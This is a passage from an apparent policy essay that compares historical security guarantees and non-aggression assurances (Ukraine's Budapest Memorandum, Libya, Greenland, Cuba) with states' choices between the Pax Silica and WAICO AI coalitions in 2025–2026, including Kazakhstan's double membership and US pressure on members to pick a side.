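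Yet sixteen years of majority public support have not led any South Korean government to start building a bomb. This suggests that Bleek and Lorber's finding about states and Sukin's finding about citizens can both hold in the same country. The government has chosen a smaller step and is pursuing nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons, following an agreement with Trump in October 2025. The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026) reports that 58 percent of Americans approve of the submarines, while 71 percent oppose a South Korean bomb.

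This restraint could end suddenly. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) describes an American survey that found support for nuclear weapons in either country could rise rapidly if the other went nuclear first. National AI projects might spread among allies in the same way, so if an AI leader lost one partner's trust, several partners could start building alternatives.

### Europe's search for a second guarantor

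European allies also have a written guarantee, but they have sought more protection. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Biden promised to defend every inch of NATO territory. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, notes that Poland nevertheless raised its military budget by 60 percent and asked to host American nuclear weapons. If Fuhrmann and Sechser are right, the weapons would do little to deter Russia, but Poland may have wanted them to reassure itself.

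Doubts about American protection grew after Trump returned to office in 2025. President Macron offered to discuss how France's nuclear forces could protect other Europeans, and in July 2025 Britain and France agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces. In March 2026 Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and let partners, including Germany and Poland, join its nuclear exercises. The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons, so Germans might one day ask whether France would risk the destruction of Paris to defend Berlin.

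The European debate has mostly been about adding a second nuclear guarantee rather than building new national arsenals. Germany can seek one from France because France ignored American advice in the 1950s and went on to develop its own nuclear weapons. If every ally accepted an AI leader's guarantee and closed its own frontier AI projects, none of them could later offer the others an alternative.

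### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

A guarantee from the United States gave Poland some protection against Russia. Ukraine had only promises of restraint, including one from Russia.

When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia. On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum promising to "respect the Independence and Sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine". They also promised not to threaten or use force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows, and not to use economic coercion to subordinate it to their own interests. Finally, they promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked in alliance with a nuclear power.

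The Budapest Memorandum contained almost no promise to defend Ukraine. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to ask the Security Council to help if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if a question arose about their commitments. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied an obligation to fight, like the one the United States had to its NATO allies.

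After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, but the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, refused to take part. President Putin suggested that a revolution in Kyiv had produced a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. Lavrov later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, but the text plainly includes other promises. In February 2022 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announced another request for consultations, and Russia invaded the rest of the country five days later. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money but no troops to fight, which broke none of their promises.

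Russia's use of force against Ukraine is a clear case of a strong state breaking a negative assurance, which it had given in the Budapest Memorandum. Russia's aims had changed since Boris Yeltsin signed the memorandum, and it had grown richer and better armed. The Security Council could not act against Russia because Russia had a veto. The memorandum set no penalty for breaking it, and Western governments imposed sanctions only after Russia had used force.

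It is harder to say whether Ukraine should have kept the nuclear weapons. It could not launch them in 1994, it would have struggled to pay for their upkeep, and both Washington and Moscow would have treated it as an outcast. But Ukraine gave up something it could not recover in exchange for promises that Russia could break at any time. An ally would be making the same kind of trade if it closed its AI programme, dispersed its researchers and relied on an AI leader's promises.

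### Nuclear assurances and Libya

Nuclear powers have kept their promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them. The United States made its promise in 1978, and by 1995 all five recognised nuclear powers had made one. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that restraint began 33 years before the American promise, so the promises may have contributed little to it.

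Most of these promises also have exceptions, which the promising state interprets for itself. Only China's is unconditional. Since 2010 the United States has excluded countries it considers in breach of their non-proliferation duties. In 2024 Russia announced that it would treat an attack by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear power as a joint attack, a description it could apply to Ukraine. Kenya could expect an AI leader to write similar exceptions into a promise about cyberattacks, perhaps for countries that harboured criminals or refused inspections.

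Libya had even less in writing than Ukraine. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States flew his nuclear equipment to Tennessee, lifted most sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Gaddafi understood that Washington wanted Libya to change its policies and not its ruler, but this was not in any treaty.

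In 2011 Gaddafi's forces advanced on a rebel city, and the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. The United States, Britain, France and others bombed his army for seven months, until rebels captured and killed him. The intervening governments had never promised to tolerate a massacre, but within days of the first strikes North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament deal as a trick to make the country defenceless.

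Gaddafi was years away from a working bomb, so the deal may not have deprived him of a deterrent. His case is still a warning to governments that fear their own people as much as foreign armies. A leading state can sincerely promise not to attack such a government and later find a reason to attack that its own voters find convincing. China's rulers would notice that Amodei's terms forbid AI-powered repression, because breaking that rule could become such a reason.

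### Greenland and the limits of a defence pact

Denmark's NATO membership gives it a much better guarantee than Ukraine ever had, and Denmark has honoured its own side of the alliance. More than 40 Danish soldiers died in Afghanistan after NATO invoked its defence clause on America's behalf. Denmark also had American promises about Greenland, a largely self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. In 1916 the United States declared that it would not object to Denmark extending its interests to all of Greenland. A 1951 defence agreement let American forces operate there without affecting Danish sovereignty.

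In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Trump refused to rule out military or economic coercion to gain control of Greenland. By December, Denmark's military intelligence service was saying that the United States no longer ruled out force, even against allies. In January 2026 Trump threatened Denmark and seven other European countries with tariffs of 10 percent, rising to 25 percent, until they agreed to a sale. Four days later, at Davos, he ruled out force and withdrew the tariff threat, citing the outline of a deal he had reached with NATO's secretary general.

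The United States did not invade Greenland, so Denmark's experience was far milder than Ukraine's. It is unclear how much the old promises contributed to this. European countries had sent small numbers of troops to the island, the European Union was preparing tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, share prices had fallen and members of Trump's own party had objected. Most of these were forms of leverage that Denmark could use because it belonged to a large market that the United States wanted to sell to.

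NATO could not easily help Denmark against American threats, because its members had designed the alliance to defend against outsiders and it depended on American strength. Even if the United States could be relied on to defend Denmark against Russia, it could still be a danger to Denmark itself. An AI settlement that promised to defend its members would likewise leave them unprotected from the leader, unless it gave them some means of resisting it.

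### Which record bears on an AI leader's offer

Security guarantees have the better record. They often fail when war comes, but many prevent war, and those from nuclear powers are among the most effective. They also tend to serve the guarantor's own interests. The United States would lose a great deal if China took Japan's islands or Russia conquered Poland, so it has reasons beyond its treaties to keep its word. This record should encourage Japan and Poland to believe an AI leader that offered to protect them from a dangerous neighbour.

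Other countries fear that an AI leader will itself dictate terms, withdraw its models or interfere in their politics. Only a negative assurance, a promise not to do these things, addresses that fear, because a promise of protection covers only threats from others. China has no use for an American promise to defend it. Indonesia might value help against criminals who use AI, but it would still have to consider what the helper could do inside its networks.

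Negative assurances have a much weaker record. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that states kept only 37 percent of the non-aggression pacts tested by war. The Soviet Union and its allies promised in the Warsaw Pact of 1955 to respect one another's independence, but Soviet troops crushed a revolution in Hungary the next year. In 1968 they invaded Czechoslovakia, another member.

The selection problem applies here as well, because when a promise of restraint is kept, there is no war for researchers to count. In October 1962 President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. The promise never became a treaty, but he and his successors kept it through the rest of the Cold War. Cuba had a superpower behind it, and an invasion could have restarted the missile crisis, whereas Russia had much less to fear when it took Crimea.

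The contrast suggests that negative assurances hold mainly where someone other than the strong state can do it serious harm for breaking them. Moscow played this role for Havana, and European markets may have done so for Denmark. If an AI leader had an overwhelming advantage, nobody could do this unless the settlement gave them the means. This is a strong argument for giving others control over something the leader would lose if it broke its assurances, and for doing so before weaker states give up anything they cannot get back.

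### Weak states that no promise protected

A fair objection is that this attention to promises is misplaced, because most strong states leave their weak neighbours alone without promising anything. The last American invasion of Canada ended in 1814. Brazil borders nine countries and has not fought a war against any of them since 1870. New Zealand has never needed Australia to promise not to attack. If restraint is normal, an AI leader might be harmless whatever it signed, and weaker states could accept its offer without solving the commitment problem.

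Conquest has become rare, as the reply says, but a low yearly risk can still be serious when the decision to trust is permanent. If a strong state has a 1 percent chance each year of turning on a particular neighbour, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. A country that can rearm or find new partners might accept that risk, but one that has closed its AI programme would have to live with the result.

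AI could change the reasons strong states have shown restraint in the past. One reason is that invasion kills their own soldiers, and drones could reduce those losses. Another is that trade usually gets a strong state most of what it wants. Trade would restrain an AI leader less if the leader could make nearly everything itself, but such a leader would also have less reason to want a neighbour's factories or workers.

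The reply is therefore more convincing about conquest, which an AI leader might find both easy and pointless, than about influence. The United States intervened repeatedly in Latin America despite long periods of peace. In January 2025, after two centuries without an invasion of Canada, Trump suggested that he could use "economic force" to make it an American state. Canada could turn to other customers and suppliers, at some expense. A country whose hospitals and tax offices all ran on the AI leader's models would find it much harder to switch.

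## What states did with the AI coalitions of 2025 and 2026

Between December 2025 and November 2026, governments had two AI coalitions to choose from. The United States launched Pax Silica, and China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Neither coalition offers the settlement that Amodei describes, and neither country has a large enough lead to impose one. But governments had to decide publicly which to join, while Washington pressed them to pick a side and, for a few weeks, withheld the best American models from them.

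### What Pax Silica asks and offers

The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The Australian Department of Industry published the full text as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The signatories hope to work together on every layer of the AI supply chain, from minerals and electricity to chips and frontier models. They intend to protect sensitive technologies, cooperate on investment security and respond to dumping and overcapacity. Dumping and overcapacity are common complaints about China, which the text does not name. The signatories will also "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology.

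That promise is weak because the declaration sets no date or quantity of chips and creates no court, penalty or voting rule. It also contains no security guarantee and does not commit the United States to limiting its own power. The European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

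Members give up little in return. The text does not require them to close their own AI programmes or stop trading with China. It also does not require them to renounce AI-powered repression, as Amodei's terms would, and this omission probably made it easier for Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan to sign.

The public money is modest. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund, less than a thousandth of what American companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. Public records do not show how much of it Congress has approved or the department has spent, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Private deals may matter more to members. According to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026), a country that joins can take part in joint AI investments, but it also comes under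 pressure to align its export controls with those of the other members.

Membership still grew quickly. India joined in February and the Philippines in April, according to the Asia Society (2026). Norway became the fifteenth signatory on 6 May. Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Kazakhstan joined around a second summit in late June, and the European Commission signed on behalf of the European Union. Italy followed in July. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the American think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August.

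At the June summit, 35 governments also signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which some news reports have confused with Pax Silica membership. The text, in the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is even looser than the declaration, and a government could sign it without changing any policy. Its signatories support regulation that favours innovation, plan joint research on energy and minerals, want private companies to invest across borders, and hope to export AI technology together.

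A smaller group went further at a "Founders Retreat" on 15 November. The seven original members, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology and its supply chains. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. No EU member signed, including the Netherlands, which controls Europe's most important supply-chain chokepoint. The State Department convened the meeting and may not have invited EU members, so their absence is not evidence that they refused. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

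Joining can still provoke opposition at home. The Philippines agreed to host an industrial hub of about 4,000 acres, the first that Pax Silica has planned around AI. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against it. A later Philippine government could find it hard to keep the commitment, even if it trusted the United States.

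### What WAICO asks and offers

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 but did not secure formal approval for it that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African states and twelve Asian states, including Indonesia and Pakistan. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to at least 34.

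The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises its principles as respect for the purposes of the UN Charter, "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. These principles do not entitle members to chips or models, or place any specific limit on China's own AI.

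Pax Silica offers its members business with the companies that make the best chips and models, but no formal say in American decisions. WAICO offers its members a seat in an international organisation, and Ikenberry would expect weaker states to value the voice this gives them. But that seat does not in itself give them a say in what China's government will allow its companies to export.

### Who joined what

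Only one country is known to have joined both coalitions. The table gives examples of each kind of state.

| Kind of state | Pax Silica only | WAICO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed | United States, Britain, India, Israel | China, Russia, Pakistan | None known |
| Non-nuclear ally with a chokepoint | Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands | None known | None known |
| Neither | Australia, the Philippines, Chile, Panama | Indonesia, Vietnam, Laos, Togo | Kazakhstan |

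The first two rows mostly follow older alignments. Russia was never likely to join an American coalition, and Japan and South Korea depend on American protection. India is the most informative case among the nuclear powers because it has no alliance with the United States. It signed Pax Silica even though Indian commentators disagreed about its purpose, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. Some thought it was about semiconductors, and others saw a club whose members could enforce chokepoints against outsiders.

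States with neither nuclear weapons nor a chokepoint joined different coalitions. In Southeast Asia, Singapore and the Philippines joined Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Vietnam, Laos and Brunei joined WAICO. Vietnam has maritime disputes with China, so its membership is hard to interpret as submission to Beijing or trust in China on security.

Most states joined neither coalition. By August, well over a hundred of the UN's 193 members were outside both, even counting every EU country as covered by the Commission's signature. Some were probably waiting, and others may have had little to offer or no invitation. Canada and Mexico are outside Pax Silica, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes their exclusion as one of the main criticisms of the initiative, along with its loose focus and non-binding terms.

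### Kazakhstan's double membership

Kazakhstan has about 21 million people, cheap electricity for data centres and large reserves of the minerals needed for advanced chips. Oil makes up about half of its exports. Its government wants AI to improve public services and become an export industry, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (October 2026), a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Kazakhstan has had an AI ministry since September 2025 and an AI law in force since January 2026, but it cannot make the chips or the most capable models itself.

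Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in late June. Three weeks later Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO. The next day, at a conference in Shanghai, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general. Tokayev said no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

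American companies supply most of what Kazakhstan needs for computing. Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. The American developer Firebird is working with the government on a data-centre complex in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The plan is for 100,000 AI chips and $10 billion of investment, and the minister hopes to open the first 186 megawatts in 2027. The two main Kazakh-language models use weights that Meta published.

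China's contribution is harder to measure. The Chinese company 01.AI helped launch another national model, AlemLLM. Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to Associated Press' *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026), but that figure covers the whole economy, not just AI. Kazakhstan also borders China and Russia, so it would probably have found it harder than Chile to stay out of WAICO.

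*Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (November 2026), an opinion piece by Allen Alekeyev in The Astana Times, argues that the government offers Washington a platform to promote American norms on AI safety and offers Beijing Kazakhstan's presence in a new institution. The piece says the government is also pursuing its own agenda. On 6 November Tokayev and King Abdullah II of Jordan hosted a meeting on AI security, where Kazakhstan presented its proposals to other Central Asian leaders.

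This is hedging by almost any definition, but Kazakhstan has more at stake with the United States than with China. Much of the Ekibastuz project would stop if the United States refused the next chip licence, whereas Kazakhstan would lose only a forum if China expelled it from WAICO. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that the country benefits from both powers but is in a "very precarious spot".

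### Washington's pressure to choose

American officials were alarmed when Kazakhstan joined the second coalition. On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, warning them that membership of Pax Silica might be incompatible with rival frameworks. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the drafters wrote, in a passage that Stanciuc quotes. They described the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment, not "merely a membership subscription". The draft did not name China.

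The letter was undated, and the State Department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". According to Alekeyev, the department had not sent the letter by 9 November and could yet change the wording. But the department had already taken a similar position in public. In a statement that the Associated Press reported on 25 October, it ruled out treating countries as trusted partners in Pax Silica if they were "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

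The word "substantively" would let Kazakhstan argue that a seat in WAICO is only a formality. It also lets Washington decide case by case which memberships to overlook. Signatories had joined the declaration as a loose statement of shared interests, but it was becoming a test of loyalty even though nobody had amended its text.

As of early November, Kazakhstan had not commented publicly on the letter and was still working with both sides. No report about the letter names a country that left either coalition because of it. Lithuania moved closer to the United States in September, when its foreign minister announced plans to join Pax Silica, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026). But Lithuania is a NATO member that fears Russia, and it probably had no interest in WAICO.

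The warning may still have deterred states that were thinking of copying Kazakhstan. No other country is known to have become a double member between August and November, but this could also be because few governments wanted to join both in the first place.

Washington might have had good reasons not to send the letter. Pax Silica exists partly to reduce dependence on Chinese minerals, and a strict rule could drive away a country with minerals to sell, just as demanding exclusivity drove away doubtful states in the earlier example. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that China needs to court third countries more than the United States does, because Washington already has a network of allies. He argues that this competition gives the countries in between some power.

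### The June cut-off and the allies' response

Some partner governments had obtained access to Anthropic's strongest models, as Australia did with Mythos. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to cut off the company's two most advanced models, which remained out of use until 1 July. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers (Fortune, 2026).

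The cut-off came six months to the day after Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed a declaration that promised to try to give trusted partners access. The United States did not break the declaration in any legal sense, but its partners learned how little the promise restrained an American government that saw a threat to its own security.

European governments kept joining during the suspension. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June, thirteen days after the suspension began, and Germany and the Netherlands joined at the same summit. The next day an Italian official confirmed that Italy would join too, despite a quarrel between Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and President Trump (Reuters, *Italy to join US-led Pax Silica AI initiative despite Trump row*, 2026). Italy signed in July.

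Europeans also continued to hedge. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty". The Commission had recently adopted a package of measures with that aim, including a plan to strengthen Europe's chip supply. French critics thought signing the declaration contradicted those measures. According to a Euronews report that Tao cites, France called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe".

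Decode39 reported that while Italy was joining the American coalition, Pax Silica, it was also bidding to host one of up to seven European AI gigafactories, for which Brussels had opened a tender worth more than €30 billion. Italy's government saw no contradiction between the two. Decode39 also sees the gigafactories as compatible with Pax Silica, and regards full European independence as unrealistic for now.

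The timing suggests that a short cut-off does not drive allies away. It is weaker evidence that they trusted the United States, because staying out of Pax Silica would not have restored anyone's access. European officials had also probably prepared to sign before 12 June, and pulling out would have meant a public dispute with Washington just when they wanted the models back.

### China's proposed export controls

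Countries that saw China as the safer supplier soon had reason for doubt too. On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese AI through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public would be exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would have a simpler licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

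The proposal is milder than the American cut-off, since it would not interrupt an existing service. But it would restrict the kind of access that a hedging state most needs, because Beijing could not cut Indonesia off from a model running in Indonesia's own data centre as it could from a Chinese company's website. A country that wants a fallback therefore has reason to download open-weight models before the final rules appear. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that exporters must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

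### Hedging or joining

All of these choices were easier than the one an AI leader would present. Signing either document required little of a government, and none of the terms, which covered supply chains and standards, amounted to submission. China's best open-weight models were only a few months behind the best American models on sale, so a government that chose badly could still hope to switch.

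One reason to call the pattern hedging is that the members committed so little. They gained some prospect of chips, investment or influence and kept nearly all their other options. The EU signed an American declaration while it paid for European chips and data centres, which fits Kuik's definition of hedging well. Kazakhstan joined both sides, and most countries joined neither. Masalimova told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging."

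On this reading, Pax Silica's growth from seven signatories to 25 is weak evidence of whether governments would accept American leadership. They may have joined because membership required almost nothing of them, and they may leave or do nothing when the United States asks for much more. The draft letter fits this interpretation, because American officials would not have needed to insist that signing was a commitment if every member had already treated it as one.

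The first argument that states were joining rather than hedging is that they rarely joined both coalitions. Leaving out the two leaders and the EU, about 23 of the UN's 191 other members had joined Pax Silica by August, and 33 had joined WAICO. If they had joined at random, about four (23 × 33/191) would have belonged to both. Only Kazakhstan did, even though neither coalition formally prohibited it. Governments did not choose at random, and many of those in Pax Silica were already American allies. But joining both would have been an easy way for a government to show that it wanted to keep its distance from both powers.

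Some members also did more than sign. Ten governments accepted a second declaration in November, after the cut-off and the State Department's warning. The United Arab Emirates proposed a system to verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. A state that mainly wanted to keep its options open would have little reason to help the leader track chips. The Emirates presumably expect more chips in return, which is joining for gain in Schweller's sense.

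Which interpretation fits better depends on the kind of state. Japan and South Korea look like joiners, but they already relied on the leader as an ally against a nearer danger, and Japan's alternative models would still give it some insurance. The Netherlands and the rest of the EU joined and hedged at once. Russia's membership of WAICO looks more like soft balancing, since it helps China build an institution that the United States does not control.

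The evidence is thinnest for states that neither have nuclear weapons nor control a chokepoint. Indonesia and Panama joined different coalitions, but neither has yet had to give up a supplier for it. Kazakhstan may be the first to have to decide whether to give one up, if Washington sends the letter while Kazakhstan is still waiting for licences for the chips at Ekibastuz.
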